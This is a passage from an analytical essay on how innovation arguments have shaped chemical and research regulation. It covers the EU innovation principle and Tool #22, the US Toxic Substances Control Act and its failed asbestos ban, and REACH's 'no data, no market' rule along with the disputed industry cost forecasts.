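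Council conclusions are political statements, not laws. In 2018 the principle also appeared in the draft regulation for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, with a planned budget of about €100 billion. This was the first time the European Parliament had to vote on a legal text containing it. The later Net-Zero Industry Act, which supports the manufacture of clean technology, goes further and calls for officials to apply the principle whenever they prepare or revise policy. The Commission proposed that act without a formal impact assessment.

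### What officials do under Tool #22

The Commission's guidance on lawmaking includes a "toolbox" of numbered chapters. Tool #22, originally #21, covers research and innovation. Officials who follow it consider, among other things:

- whether the law would make research and investment easier or harder, and for which companies
- whether it would leave room for new technologies and business models, or lock in existing ones
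- how its effects on innovation would change over the longer term
- whether another kind of rule would achieve the goal with less damage to innovation

They can answer by consulting companies and researchers, comparing scenarios, or using figures such as patents and research spending. The tool also suggests ways to write the law, such as using performance standards, allowing experiments, or adding an expiry date.

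Suppose officials want to reduce solvent fumes from paint. One draft rule requires all paint to be water-based, while another limits the fumes and lets manufacturers choose the formula. Officials using Tool #22 would notice that the first draft rules out any cleaner paint that is not water-based, and would probably prefer the second. The tool is much more useful for testing whether a less burdensome rule would work than for deciding whether to limit fumes at all, because it sets no threshold for how much lost innovation would justify accepting more illness.

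Officials are also free to ignore Tool #22, because it is not mandatory.

### How often officials have used it

Renda and colleagues examined all 219 impact assessments that the Commission published from 2020 to 2025, using AI to help with the scoring. They judged 65 to 70 percent of them moderately or highly relevant to innovation.

| What the documents contain | Number out of 219 |
|---|---|
| A reference to Tool #22 | 1 |
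| A direct reference to the innovation principle | 2 |
| Research or innovation indicators in the analysis of competitiveness | 13 |
| An explicit assessment of effects on research and innovation | 40 (18%) |
| Criticism by the Commission's review board of points relevant to innovation | 54 (25%) |
| A reference to foresight, scenarios or long-term trends | 66 (30%) |

The one assessment that mentions Tool #22 is for the EU's AI Act. The two that mention the innovation principle concern criteria for green investments and a partnership on measurement science. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the assessments, never mentioned the principle in its criticisms.

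The board had reported that about 35 percent of assessments in 2017 and 2018 analysed effects on innovation, so the 18 percent looks like a sharp fall. Some of the difference may come from what each reviewer counted as an assessment. The European Parliament's research service looked at 143 assessments from 2019 to 2024 and found that 24 (17 percent) assessed effects on economic innovation. Another 33 did so partially, which brings the share to 40 percent if they are included. It is therefore unclear how far attention to innovation declined, but there is no sign that the principle increased it.

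The analysis was also often poor. Officials tended to assume that a law would help innovation by making the legal position clearer, and seldom compared how their options would affect innovation. The review board repeatedly asked for evidence. Industry had wanted the check to expose the damage done by regulation, but officials often used innovation to argue for the law they were proposing.

As a formal requirement, the principle has had very little force. Renda and colleagues call it a "framing and enabling device" and found no law to which officials had fully and rigorously applied it. But they think it helped make innovation a legitimate concern in regulation and gave officials a rationale for regulatory sandboxes. Some of the methods that Tool #22 recommends, such as performance standards, were already common in EU law, so their use is weak evidence that the tool had an effect.

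The study could also have missed some of the principle's influence. If a company persuades officials to drop a proposal before they assess it, there is no document to count. The competitiveness check, added to the guidance in 2023, covers innovation along with costs, small companies and foreign competition, and may have partly replaced the principle.

Some of the most important recent changes had no full impact assessment. In 2025 the Commission proposed ten "omnibus" packages that amend several laws at once to simplify them. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) puts the recurring savings from these and other simplification proposals at €15 billion or more, if Parliament and the Council adopt them. Renda and colleagues concluded that innovation served mainly as a "strategic narrative" in the packages on digital rules and defence. Innovation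 framing may now have more influence through this simplification drive than it ever had through the innovation principle.

### The dispute over precaution

The chief executives argued that EU lawmakers paid too little attention to innovation and too often let precaution prevail, and their supporters see the innovation principle as a correction. Robert-Jan Smits, who ran the Commission's research department, said it would stand alongside the precautionary principle, so all future policies would have to balance innovation against the protection of citizens. His claim is much stronger than anything in Tool #22, which officials may disregard.

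Critics reply that the two principles do not have the same standing. The precautionary principle is in the EU treaties, and courts and scholars have developed it over decades. The innovation principle has no comparable legal basis, as Renda and colleagues confirm. Geert van Calster, a law professor at the University of Leuven, thought industry was trying to create one by repetition. "The more documents you can get it included in", he said, the more people will believe that it is a real principle. The principle did spread through official documents, but its near absence from impact assessments suggests that repetition has not yet given it much authority. A court or a future Commission could still rely on the documents that mention it.

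Van Calster, with Kathleen Garnett and Leonie Reins, also criticised the principle's content, objecting that the European Risk Forum's version considered only jobs, growth and competitiveness, whereas EU law also protects consumers and the environment. The Commission's version largely meets this objection. Its research department says policy should encourage innovations that help achieve the EU's environmental and social objectives as well as its economic ones, so a new pesticide would not count as a benefit merely because it is new.

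Corporate Europe Observatory makes a more practical objection. Nobody has defined "innovation", so companies can easily claim that a law will harm innovation, and the impact assessment lets them do so early. The forum's lobbying gives this some support. In March 2015 it told Commission officials that the EU's chemicals law, REACH, "stigmatises" certain products and that laws of this kind should trigger the principle. A demanding review board is a partial safeguard, because it can ask either side for evidence. Yet most of the evidence on costs and future products comes from companies, as it did when BAT first took an interest in impact assessment.

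The two camps also disagree about how precaution affects innovation. Corporate Europe Observatory points to the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where increasingly strict rules led companies to develop safer substitutes. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues that innovation can go in many directions and that precaution helps society choose among them. Like Porter's argument, the ozone example does not show that the new products make up for any that companies abandoned. The defenders, for their part, have not shown that precaution is to blame for Europe's weak record in commercialising research, which could have many causes, including a shortage of finance.

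A requirement to examine effects on innovation is reasonable in itself, because officials who never look for lost products will miss them. The principle would threaten precaution if officials treated a possible loss of innovation as a reason to delay protection against a serious danger. The Commission has never explained how officials should weigh the innovation principle against the precautionary principle. A study by Renda identified this gap in 2019, and Renda and colleagues listed it again in 2026.

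### The missing stress test

Plans for a European Innovation Act offered another chance to strengthen the check. Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, described an "innovation stress test" that officials could apply when preparing or revising laws. EAIF (2025), a group calling for less red tape for startups, asked the Commission to include such a test and focus on the effects on young and growing companies. By March 2026 the proposal had been delayed by negative opinions from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, according to Table.Media's *European Innovation Act* (2026).

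The European Commission's *European Innovation Act* (2026), proposed on 9 September 2026, aims to remove two barriers. One is the lack of common rules for public bodies that buy research and development, which accounts for 0.6 percent of public purchasing in the EU and 3.5 percent in the United States. The other is the lack of a common method for valuing patents and other intellectual property, which makes it harder for young companies to borrow against them. Neither barrier concerns how officials assess new laws, so the Commission seems to have dropped the stress test from the plan.

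The Commission made a separate proposal on regulatory sandboxes the same day. It is a recommendation to national governments and would not bind them (Divissenko 2026, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*).

In April 2026 the European Commission announced that officials would begin each impact assessment with a "matrix of key impacts" and concentrate on the effects that matter most for that law. It also wants the European Parliament and the Council to assess the effects of their own major amendments, including those on innovation. The Council has never assessed its amendments, and Parliament no longer does, so a law can change substantially after the Commission's analysis without a new assessment.

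## The test of unreasonable risk: chemicals in the United States, 1976 to 2016

EU officials could ignore the innovation principle because it was only guidance, but forty years earlier the US Congress had put a similar idea into a binding law. The *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals, but left pesticides, medicines, food, cosmetics and tobacco to other laws. In the opening section, Congress told the agency to use this power so as not to "impede unduly or create unnecessary economic barriers to technological innovation". The same sentence makes safety the law's "primary purpose", so innovation ranked below health. Congress did not say which barriers would count as unnecessary.

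President Ford signed the act five years after the first bill was introduced. *From Microbes to Men*, a 1976 commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter, called the scheme cumbersome in some respects and blamed the close balance of opposing forces in Congress. The innovation clause resembles the argument that industries make against safety rules, but this does not prove that chemical companies drafted it. Another limit, the duty to choose the least burdensome rule, has a clearer origin. Senator Cannon sponsored it, and he told the Senate that he did not want the head of the EPA to impose one control when a less burdensome one would also be effective.

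### How the Act worked

The Act treated old and new chemicals differently. The EPA listed the chemicals already in commerce, and any chemical not on the list counted as new. The list had about 62,000 chemicals when reviews began in 1979. Congress let companies go on selling all of them without testing them or asking permission.

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance, and the agency could extend this period by up to 90 days. The company had to submit any safety data it already had, but the Act did not require a basic set of tests. If the EPA did nothing, the company could start production. American drug approval had worked in much the same way until 1962.

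The EPA could hold up a new chemical for lack of information only if it found that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment would have substantial exposure to it. To do so, it had to propose an order at least 45 days before the notice period ended. If the company then filed specific objections, the order did not take effect, and the EPA had to drop the matter or ask a federal court for an injunction.

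To order tests on a chemical, old or new, the EPA had to issue a formal rule and show that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that one of two further conditions held. The first was that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". This was partly circular, because the EPA needed some evidence of danger before it could order the tests that would reveal the danger. The second, large production combined with substantial exposure, required no evidence of harm, but the EPA still had to collect and defend the figures. Congress had declared in the law's opening section that manufacturers should be responsible for developing safety data, but in practice they had to pay for tests only after the EPA had justified them.

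Restricting an old chemical was harder still. The EPA had to conclude that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, but Congress never defined "unreasonable risk". The agency had to consider the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the effects of a rule on the economy, small businesses and technological innovation. The law listed measures ranging from a total ban to warning labels, and the EPA had to use the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. Opponents could cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. Courts could then overturn the rule if "substantial evidence" did not support it, a stricter test than they applied to most agency rules.

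### Ten years of work on asbestos

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case. Manufacturers used this fibrous mineral in insulation, cement pipe, roofing and brake linings because it resists heat and corrosion. Workers who breathe the fibres can develop lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the membrane around the lungs) or asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). An EPA official described the link between asbestos and cancer as among the strongest ever seen.

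The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action on asbestos, and it issued a ban in July 1989. Senator Max Baucus later cited the "10-year analysis" and the 45,000 pages of evidence as a sign that the law was unworkable. In *Unreasonable Risk* (2023), the legal scholar Rothschild used the EPA's archives to show that analysis took up only a small part of the decade. From 1981 to 1983, the Reagan administration's appointees tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the industry. In 1984, the EPA sent two draft rules to the White House budget office for a 60-day review. The Asbestos Information Association, which represented manufacturers, and the Canadian embassy both lobbied the budget office. The office blocked the rules for nearly two years, until a congressional investigation forced it to give way. Hearings, comments and revisions took almost three more years, including nine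 days in which EPA officials answered cross-examination. Together, these steps took nearly seven of the ten years.

The trade association said that OSHA should handle asbestos through exposure limits, and that the remaining risk was smaller than many other workplace risks. Lost innovation was not its main argument.

The final rule would have ended most uses of asbestos in three stages between 1990 and 1996. The EPA estimated that it would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. The cost would be $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. That works out at roughly $2 million to $5 million a life on average, but the average concealed enormous differences between products. Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives, at a relatively low cost. The estimates for the other products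 were much less favourable:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

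### The judgment of 1991

Manufacturers challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and won. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), three judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that the EPA could use the Act against a hazard found in many industries, but they objected to how the agency had justified the ban.

The judges relied mainly on the EPA's duty to choose the least burdensome rule. The EPA had compared the effects of a ban with those of no further regulation. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost. The judges said it should have started with the mildest measure and worked upwards, weighing costs and benefits at each step. They added that a ban could not stand "if there is any other regulation" that would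 reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The judges also criticised how the EPA had calculated the benefits of the bans. It had counted lives saved only until 2000, although a worker who was 20 at the time would remain at risk for more than 30 years after that. It then cited the later lives it had not counted to justify bans that looked very expensive. The judges refused to let it use unquantified benefits as a "trump card". The EPA had also changed its method of estimating exposure after the hearings closed. The change raised the expected benefits by more than a third, and opponents had no chance to contest it.

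The third problem was the risk from substitutes. Water companies would have replaced much asbestos pipe with PVC, whose manufacture exposes workers to vinyl chloride. In a separate proceeding, the EPA had put the cancer risk from PVC plants at up to 20 deaths a year, whereas the pipe ban would save about three lives in 13 years. The agency had not compared the two risks. It also had not studied whether replacement brakes without asbestos would cause more road deaths in cars designed for asbestos brakes. Rothschild thinks the judges were too ready to believe the industry on this point, since Europeans already drove with substitute brakes. But the judges also had a study by mechanical engineers that raised doubts about replacement brakes, and the EPA itself had commissioned it.

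It was the EPA that relied on innovation in the case, arguing that it could ban products with no existing substitute because inventive companies would soon develop one. The judges agreed that "a product ban can lead to great innovation", but held that the agency needed a stronger case when no substitute existed. The loss of new products was not their reason for striking down the rule, and the duty to find the least burdensome measure counted far more against the ban than the innovation clause did.

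The court left in place the ban on products that were no longer sold in the US when the EPA issued the rule, and it accepted that the agency could ban future uses of asbestos. It sent the rest of the rule back to the EPA for reconsideration, and the agency never reissued it.

### Whether the law or the agency was at fault

Many environmental groups and members of Congress concluded that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it could not ban anything. Rothschild disagrees, arguing that the ban could have passed a cost-benefit test if the agency had tried to justify it that way. EPA staff objected on principle to putting a price on a life. They counted deaths among some groups of workers but left out deaths among the general public, although they had estimates of those too.

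Rothschild redid the calculation for the 1984 drafts. She added deaths among city dwellers and from other diseases, which brought the total to about 4,400, and valued each death at $3.7 million, the middle of the EPA's range. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the benefits came to $7.5 billion and the costs to $5.8 billion. At the 10 percent rate the budget office preferred, the benefits were $1.4 billion and the costs $1.9 billion.

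These figures give less support to the rule that the court reviewed. By 1989 companies had stopped selling several asbestos products and OSHA had tightened its limits, so a ban would have prevented fewer deaths. Rothschild values the 202 lives at about $330 million, against costs of $450 million. The benefits would exceed the costs only if the EPA also counted people it had left out. In her 1984 total, Rothschild also assumes that the ban would have prevented every estimated death among city dwellers, although it would not have removed asbestos already in buildings.

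She is more convincing about what happened after the judgment. The EPA's general counsel, E. Donald Elliott, thought the agency could not meet the literal demand to consider every alternative. But he believed the judges really wanted evidence that it had considered milder measures and rejected them for sensible reasons, and he urged staff to try again. A former director of the toxics office also thought the agency should have redone the rule or appealed to the Supreme Court. Instead, the demoralised agency went back to seeking voluntary agreements. The wording of the law made a ban difficult, but it does not fully explain why the EPA gave up.

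It is also hard to say how many people died as a result. Recent estimates put US deaths from workplace exposure to asbestos at more than 40,000 a year. But the diseases asbestos causes take 10 to 40 years to appear, so many of the victims breathed the fibres before any ban could have taken effect.

### What the Act achieved

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 grandfathered chemicals since 1979 and had issued few rules restricting them. After the 1991 judgment, the EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the same power before Congress amended the law in 2016.

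In 1998 the EPA, with industry and environmental groups, started a voluntary programme in which companies supplied basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. That was more than ten times as many as the agency had covered with orders in a quarter of a century. Companies declined to test another 300 chemicals on the original list, and GAO doubted whether the data would be enough to determine the risks.

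The EPA had also reviewed more than 40,000 proposed new chemicals, about 20,000 of which companies later made. Only around 15 percent of the companies' notices contained any health or safety test data. For the rest, the agency predicted toxicity with models that compare a new molecule with similar ones already tested. The models worked better for some effects than for others. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, they predicted the toxicity of certain polymers to rainbow trout very accurately, but were wrong about the effect on algae in about a quarter of cases. The EPA believed the models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a harmful chemical. About 80 percent of notices went no further than this first screening. A company could later produce much more of a chemical than it had forecast, usually without having to notify the agency again.

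State legislatures acted where the EPA did not. By the 2010s there were more than 1,100 state laws on harmful chemicals, and manufacturers who had been content with a weak federal law began to ask for a stronger one that would override state laws.

### Whether the light regime helped innovation

Defenders of the Act can point to a steady supply of new products, as companies introduced more than 700 new chemicals a year on average. According to IACIR's *Is the TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?*, a brief published at Indiana University, new products have consistently brought in 10 to 20 percent of American chemical manufacturers' revenue. Industry representatives told GAO that some chemicals sell for only a short time, so companies have to decide quickly whether to make them. Required testing that took a year and cost several hundred thousand dollars could easily have made such a product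 unprofitable.

These figures show that innovation continued under the Act, but they don't show that the Act's light regulation was the cause. Companies might have launched nearly as many chemicals under stricter rules, and a count of new chemicals doesn't measure how useful or safe they were.

Critics of grandfathering also argue that the Act held back the most valuable kind of innovation, replacing dangerous chemicals with safer ones. Suppose an old degreasing solvent sells for $2 a litre, and a company develops a less toxic one that costs $2.20. The company must submit a notice and wait 90 days, while the seller of the old solvent has to do neither. Neither seller has to test its product, so a factory owner knows that the new solvent costs 20 cents more but has no evidence that it is safer. The company could pay to test its own solvent, but to show that it is less toxic it would also need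 test results for the old one.

The direct disadvantage for new chemicals was usually small, since most companies only had to file a notice and wait. It was larger for chemicals that resembled known toxic ones, because the EPA singled these out for closer review. A new chemical could therefore face questions that a similar but more toxic chemical already on the market had never faced.

Grandfathering probably mattered more through its effect on demand. A manufacturer has less reason to pay for a substitute if the old chemical is unlikely to be restricted. By the time of the judgment, after the EPA had spent years preparing a ban, car makers had moved most new vehicles to asbestos-free disc brakes. But asbestos victims were also filing thousands of lawsuits a year by the mid-1980s, which may have influenced the car makers as much as the prospect of a ban. When Maine restricted the plastics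 chemical bisphenol A, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products, including those sold outside Maine. The restriction evidently led Hasbro to change materials, though the new ones were not necessarily safer.

Opponents of reform used innovation framing to defend the existing law. Logomasini, writing for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warned in *The Real Meaning of "TSCA Modernization"* (2012) that a stronger law would undermine innovation and growth while bringing "no measurable public health benefits". The harm to innovation is plausible for products with small markets. The claim about health benefits is harder to defend, because nobody can measure the benefit of controlling untested chemicals. Testing either claim properly requires a comparison with a place where companies had to supply safety data before selling a chemical.

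## The rule of no data, no market: chemicals in the European Union

REACH, the European Union's law on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, made safety data a condition of selling chemicals there. EU lawmakers adopted it in December 2006, and it came into force the following June. One of its articles is headed "No data, no market". According to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), the law is also meant to enhance innovation and competitiveness. In the years of debate before it was adopted, supporters and opponents both claimed that their position was better for innovation.

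### New chemicals under the old rules

Before REACH, EU law treated a chemical as "existing" if it was on the market in September 1981 and as "new" if it arrived later. The Commission's White Paper of February 2001, which set out the plan for REACH, counted 100,106 existing chemicals and estimated that companies still sold about 30,000 of them in amounts above a tonne a year. Existing chemicals made up more than 99 percent of the volume on the market, but they did not have to undergo the same tests as new ones. The authorities had to assess their risks, and had picked only about 140 for a full assessment. Companies had introduced about 2,700 new chemicals since 1981, and had to supply test results for each one once its sales reached 10 kilograms a year.

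Like American critics, supporters of REACH objected that this grandfathering protected untested chemicals from possibly safer competitors. The 2,700 new chemicals average about 135 a year, while American companies introduced more than 700 a year under their lighter law. The two counts cover slightly different kinds of chemical, so the real gap may be smaller, but the comparison is still good reason to think that testing requirements can keep new chemicals off the market.

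REACH requires the same kinds of data on old and new chemicals, and it raised the threshold for new ones from 10 kilograms to one tonne a year. A company selling 500 kilograms of a new pigment a year used to need test results, but under REACH it does not have to register the pigment. Equal treatment came slowly, because old chemicals sold in small volumes had until 2018 to register, while new ones had to register before going on sale.

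### How REACH divides the burden of proof

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The amount of data it must submit depends on the volume, which is a rough measure of how many people the chemical might reach.

| Tonnes a year per company | Main data required | Deadline for most existing chemicals |
|---|---|---|
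| 1–10 | Physical and chemical properties, plus basic toxicity tests for new chemicals and for old ones that show signs of risk | 2018 |
| 10–100 | Also short-term animal tests and a report on safe use | 2018 |
| 100–1,000 | Also longer animal tests, including effects on unborn young | 2013 |
| Over 1,000 | Also long-term and reproductive studies | 2010 |

Companies that sell the same chemical share their data and split the cost. ECHA checks that a registration is complete, but does not certify that the chemical is safe. REACH is less strict than premarket approval for drugs, because a company must produce evidence but does not have to convince a regulator before it starts selling.

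The second process, evaluation, comes later. ECHA examines a sample of the registrations in detail and can order missing tests. The sample was originally at least 5 percent of registrations and has been at least 20 percent since 2020. National authorities also investigate individual chemicals that worry them.

Authorisation puts the heaviest burden of proof on companies. The EU lists certain very dangerous chemicals, such as some carcinogens, and sets a date after which nobody may use them without permission. An applicant must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

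Under the restriction process, by contrast, the authorities must show that a chemical poses an unacceptable risk before they limit or ban it. They have an advantage over the American officials who tried to ban asbestos, because companies have already had to supply data on the chemical's hazards and uses.

Researchers can use less than a tonne of a chemical a year without registering it. A company developing a product or process can use more than that for five years if it notifies ECHA, which may extend the period by up to five years, or ten for medicines. The exemption spares companies the cost of registering chemicals that never lead to a product. It does not help when a successful chemical sells too little to cover the cost of registering it.

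### The forecasts of lost output and jobs

In 2002 the Federation of German Industries (BDI) commissioned the best-known forecast from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. In the worst of its three scenarios, Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs and 6.4 percent of its gross value added, according to *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019), a retrospective by ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals. In September 2003 the BDI presented another study by the same consultancy and warned of 1.7 million lost jobs, Carstens reported in *Chemicals policy 'threatens German jobs'* (2003).

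French chemical makers hired Mercer Management Consulting to study the effects of REACH. BioPharma-Reporter's *French study evaluates consequences of REACH legislation* (2004) reports that the study estimated up to €800 million in testing costs, 360,000 lost jobs and a 1.6 percent (€28 billion) reduction in French GDP within ten years. A study by Arthur D. Little for the European Parliament's industry committee predicted losses of 2.9 percent of GDP and 24.7 percent of production, and a weaker capacity to innovate, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Euro Parliament unveils REACH study* (2004).

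In the French forecast, the loss of GDP is 35 times the cost of testing. A large multiple can be plausible, because a rule can cause losses even when nobody pays to comply. Suppose an additive earns its maker €5,000 a year and would cost €40,000 to register, so the maker withdraws it. A paint company that relied on it now has to spend €300,000 on a new formula. The rule has cost €300,000 plus the additive maker's lost profit, though nobody has paid for registration. The dispute was about how often withdrawals would cause such losses.

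Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, invited economists and chemicals specialists to examine the first Arthur D. Little study in February 2003. *Methodological problems of assessing the economic impacts of EU chemicals policy*, which the agency published with their conclusions, strongly criticized the study. The firm had relied on one, two or three people for each industry, some of whom supplied the information for several industries. The consultants had mostly chosen industries that feared the law, and then scaled up the answers to the whole economy. In the "clouds" scenario, as much as 90 percent of the lost production came from delays in registration and licensing, and the model did not allow for companies or officials getting faster with practice.

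The study also did not forecast what would happen without REACH. The experts expected companies to replace about a third of the chemicals in use within ten years anyway, and many low-value ones to disappear. Without that forecast, the consultants could not separate these changes from the effects of the law. The experts concluded that nobody could validate the figures for lost jobs and output.

The host, an environment ministry's agency, was not neutral, and the list of participants includes nobody from Arthur D. Little or the BDI. But the experts also found the study's account of the textile industry very useful, and thought the details could help officials spare particular products from excessive hardship. The interviews could show where REACH might hurt, but they were too few to support a figure for the whole German economy.

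The Nordic Council of Ministers paid for a rival forecast by Frank Ackerman and Rachel Massey, *The True Costs of REACH*. They put the direct cost at about €3.5 billion over 11 years and the indirect cost at one and a half times that amount. According to the environmental news site edie, they calculated that the latest German study put indirect costs at 650 times direct costs.

### The campaign in Europe and Washington

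European governments took up the industry's case in the summer of 2003. In August the German economy and environment ministers, the chemical industry and its trade union jointly warned that the draft endangered competitiveness and jobs, according to Agence Europe's *German government, chemical industry and trade unions* (2003). On 20 September Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder wrote to the president of the Commission, fearing "risks of deindustrialization" and a loss of international competitiveness, according to Leblond's *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation* (2003). They also wanted competitiveness ministers to have an effective role in handling the law, a request the Danish prime minister quoted to his parliament in *Spm. nr. S 836* (Jespersen and Rasmussen, 2003). On 22 September most of those ministers asked the Commission to limit its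 proposals to what was strictly necessary.

The US government had been working against REACH since early 2001. The main account is *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004), which the Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform prepared for the congressman Henry Waxman, using emails, diplomatic cables and memos that an environmental group had obtained. In March 2002 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told 36 US diplomatic posts outside the EU to raise the plan with their host governments. He warned that it threatened $8.8 billion worth of products. The figure came from a draft study by the American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade association, and the documents contain no sign that officials had checked it.

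In 2003 a US trade official asked the chemical industry and the chip maker Intel for "themes" to use against REACH. One theme was that the law would "stifle innovation and the introduction of new safer chemicals". All 11 of the industry's themes appeared in Powell's next cable, later that month, though it said more cautiously that compliance costs "may negatively impact innovation". The other themes included calls for a cost-benefit analysis and wider consultation, which were reasonable requests. Officials and lobbyists also divided up the European capitals and agreed to "get to the Swedes and Finns and neutralize their environmental arguments".

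The American Chemistry Council told its members that the campaign had "brought about significant concessions". But a trade association has a reason to claim success, and European companies and three of Europe's most powerful leaders were also demanding similar changes. The documents show that the industry supplied the US government's arguments, but not how much the Americans contributed to the result.

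### What lawmakers weakened

The Commission published a detailed draft in May 2003, took comments until July, and made its formal proposal on 29 October. Between the draft and the proposal, it removed polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, from registration. It also relaxed the rules for chemicals in manufactured goods and reduced the requirements for volumes of 1 to 10 tonnes. Leblond reports that the Commission cut its estimate of the direct cost from €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion over 11 years, plus about €5.2 billion in costs to companies that use chemicals.

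Parliament and the Council made further changes before the law passed. Most existing chemicals in the 1-to-10-tonne band no longer needed toxicity tests unless there were signs of risk, although the White Paper had planned to rely mainly on cheap laboratory methods for this band anyway. The last registration deadline, which the White Paper had set for 2012, became 2018. Some supporters wanted the EU to refuse authorisation whenever a safer alternative existed, but the final law lets companies keep using certain dangerous chemicals if they control the risk adequately. Lawmakers also strengthened one provision by requiring every applicant for authorisation to analyse the alternatives.

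These changes make the early forecasts harder to judge. Arthur D. Little's first study modelled the White Paper, not the law that passed, so some of the gap between its forecast and the outcome may reflect concessions the study helped to win. The changes also show that a cheaper rule was possible, since the Commission cut the estimated direct cost by about four-fifths and kept the basic duty to supply data. Nobody knows how much protection the EU gave up, because companies never had to register the polymers.

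### Costs and benefits so far

By the final deadline in 2018, companies had filed 90,637 registrations covering 21,601 chemicals. ChemSec puts the cost of registration at €3 billion over 11 years, or about 0.05 percent of the chemical industry's sales. This falls between the Commission's estimate of €2.3 billion and the Nordic study's estimate of €3.5 billion. ChemSec unfairly contrasts its figure with a forecast of €20 billion to €30 billion from Cefic, the European chemical makers' association. Cefic was forecasting the total cost of REACH, while the €3 billion leaves out authorisation, restrictions and the costs to companies that buy chemicals.

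The forecasts of mass unemployment were wrong by a much wider margin. A loss of 2.35 million jobs would have been about 6 percent of German employment, but employment grew by several million between 2003 and 2018. Many other things affected the German economy in those years, so smaller losses caused by REACH could easily have gone unnoticed.

The number of chemicals registered was also well below the White Paper's estimate of 30,000. Some companies probably withdrew chemicals to avoid the cost, as the industry had predicted. But the 30,000 was only an estimate, and the German experts had expected low-value chemicals accounting for 20 percent of the market to disappear even without REACH. If a fifth of the 30,000 had gone anyway, 24,000 would have remained, leaving a much smaller drop to attribute to REACH.

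The benefits are harder to measure. Before the law passed, the Commission estimated that the law could prevent 2,200 to 4,300 cases of occupational cancer a year and bring health benefits of around €50 billion over 30 years. Even a sixth of that sum would slightly exceed the roughly €7.5 billion that the Commission expected companies to pay, though this comparison ignores that the costs come earlier. The estimate was only an order of magnitude, and records of illness can't yet confirm it because many of the cancers would have appeared decades after exposure.

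The evidence on restrictions is more direct. ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions* estimates that they reduce the exposure of at least 7 million consumers and workers and prevent more than 95,000 tonnes of harmful emissions. Most of the costs come from switching to safer chemicals or other technologies. ECHA helps run the system it is assessing, and its exposure figures do not show how many people would have become ill without the restrictions.

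The restriction process is slow. According to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026), the EU had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, and another 6 were in the final stages. In January 2023 five European countries proposed restricting PFAS, a large family of very long-lasting chemicals found in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. In April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said only that the measure might come by the end of the year.

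Poor data contribute to the delay. When ECHA has examined registrations closely, it has often found required information missing. It then has to order new tests and wait for the results, while the company can go on selling its chemical. In practice, companies have often met the rule of no data, no market by submitting a complete form, even if the data in it were inadequate.

### Evidence on innovation and small companies

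The Commission has studied the effects of REACH on innovation several times, but its methods measure the burden of compliance better than the loss of products. For *Monitoring Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), its consultants used interviews, data on small companies and on how registrants shared costs, and a simulation that repeated the calculations with randomly varied inputs. Companies have a stake in their answers about lost products, and a survey can easily miss companies that gave up a chemical or left the market.

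The evidence on small companies also has a timing problem. The 2015 study came three years before the last deadline, for registering chemicals in volumes of 1 to 100 tonnes. The Commission's 2018 review also covered innovation and small companies, but drew mainly on evidence from 2010 to 2016. Small companies often make small volumes and have fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost. Spread over the first year's sales, a €50,000 registration adds €10 a kilogram for a company selling 5 tonnes and 5 cents a kilogram for one selling 1,000 tonnes, before counting the extra tests that the larger volume requires.

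REACH also applied to the whole EU, so researchers have no comparable European companies outside it to study. Comparing the EU with the United States would also capture differences in energy prices, demand and finance. But REACH has cut-offs at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, like the French threshold of 50 employees, and economists could check whether companies keep their volumes just below them. That would reveal some of the lost growth, though not the chemicals that companies never developed.

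### The revision and the simplification package in late 2026

In 2020 the Commission announced that it would revise REACH. It proposed simplifying procedures, registering some polymers, asking for more data on low-volume chemicals and adding a safety margin for mixtures. It also proposed the "essential use" concept, which would allow the most harmful chemicals only where society really needed them. In *REACH-Revision* (2022), the BDI opposed applying this concept generally, arguing that companies should be free to use even hazardous chemicals if the risk is acceptable.

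Industry again forecast very large losses. Cefic's *Economic Analysis of the Impacts of the EU Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability* estimated that planned reforms would reduce turnover by €47 billion to €80 billion a year. Like the first German study of REACH, it came before the Commission had settled the details, so it was based on assumptions about the rules.

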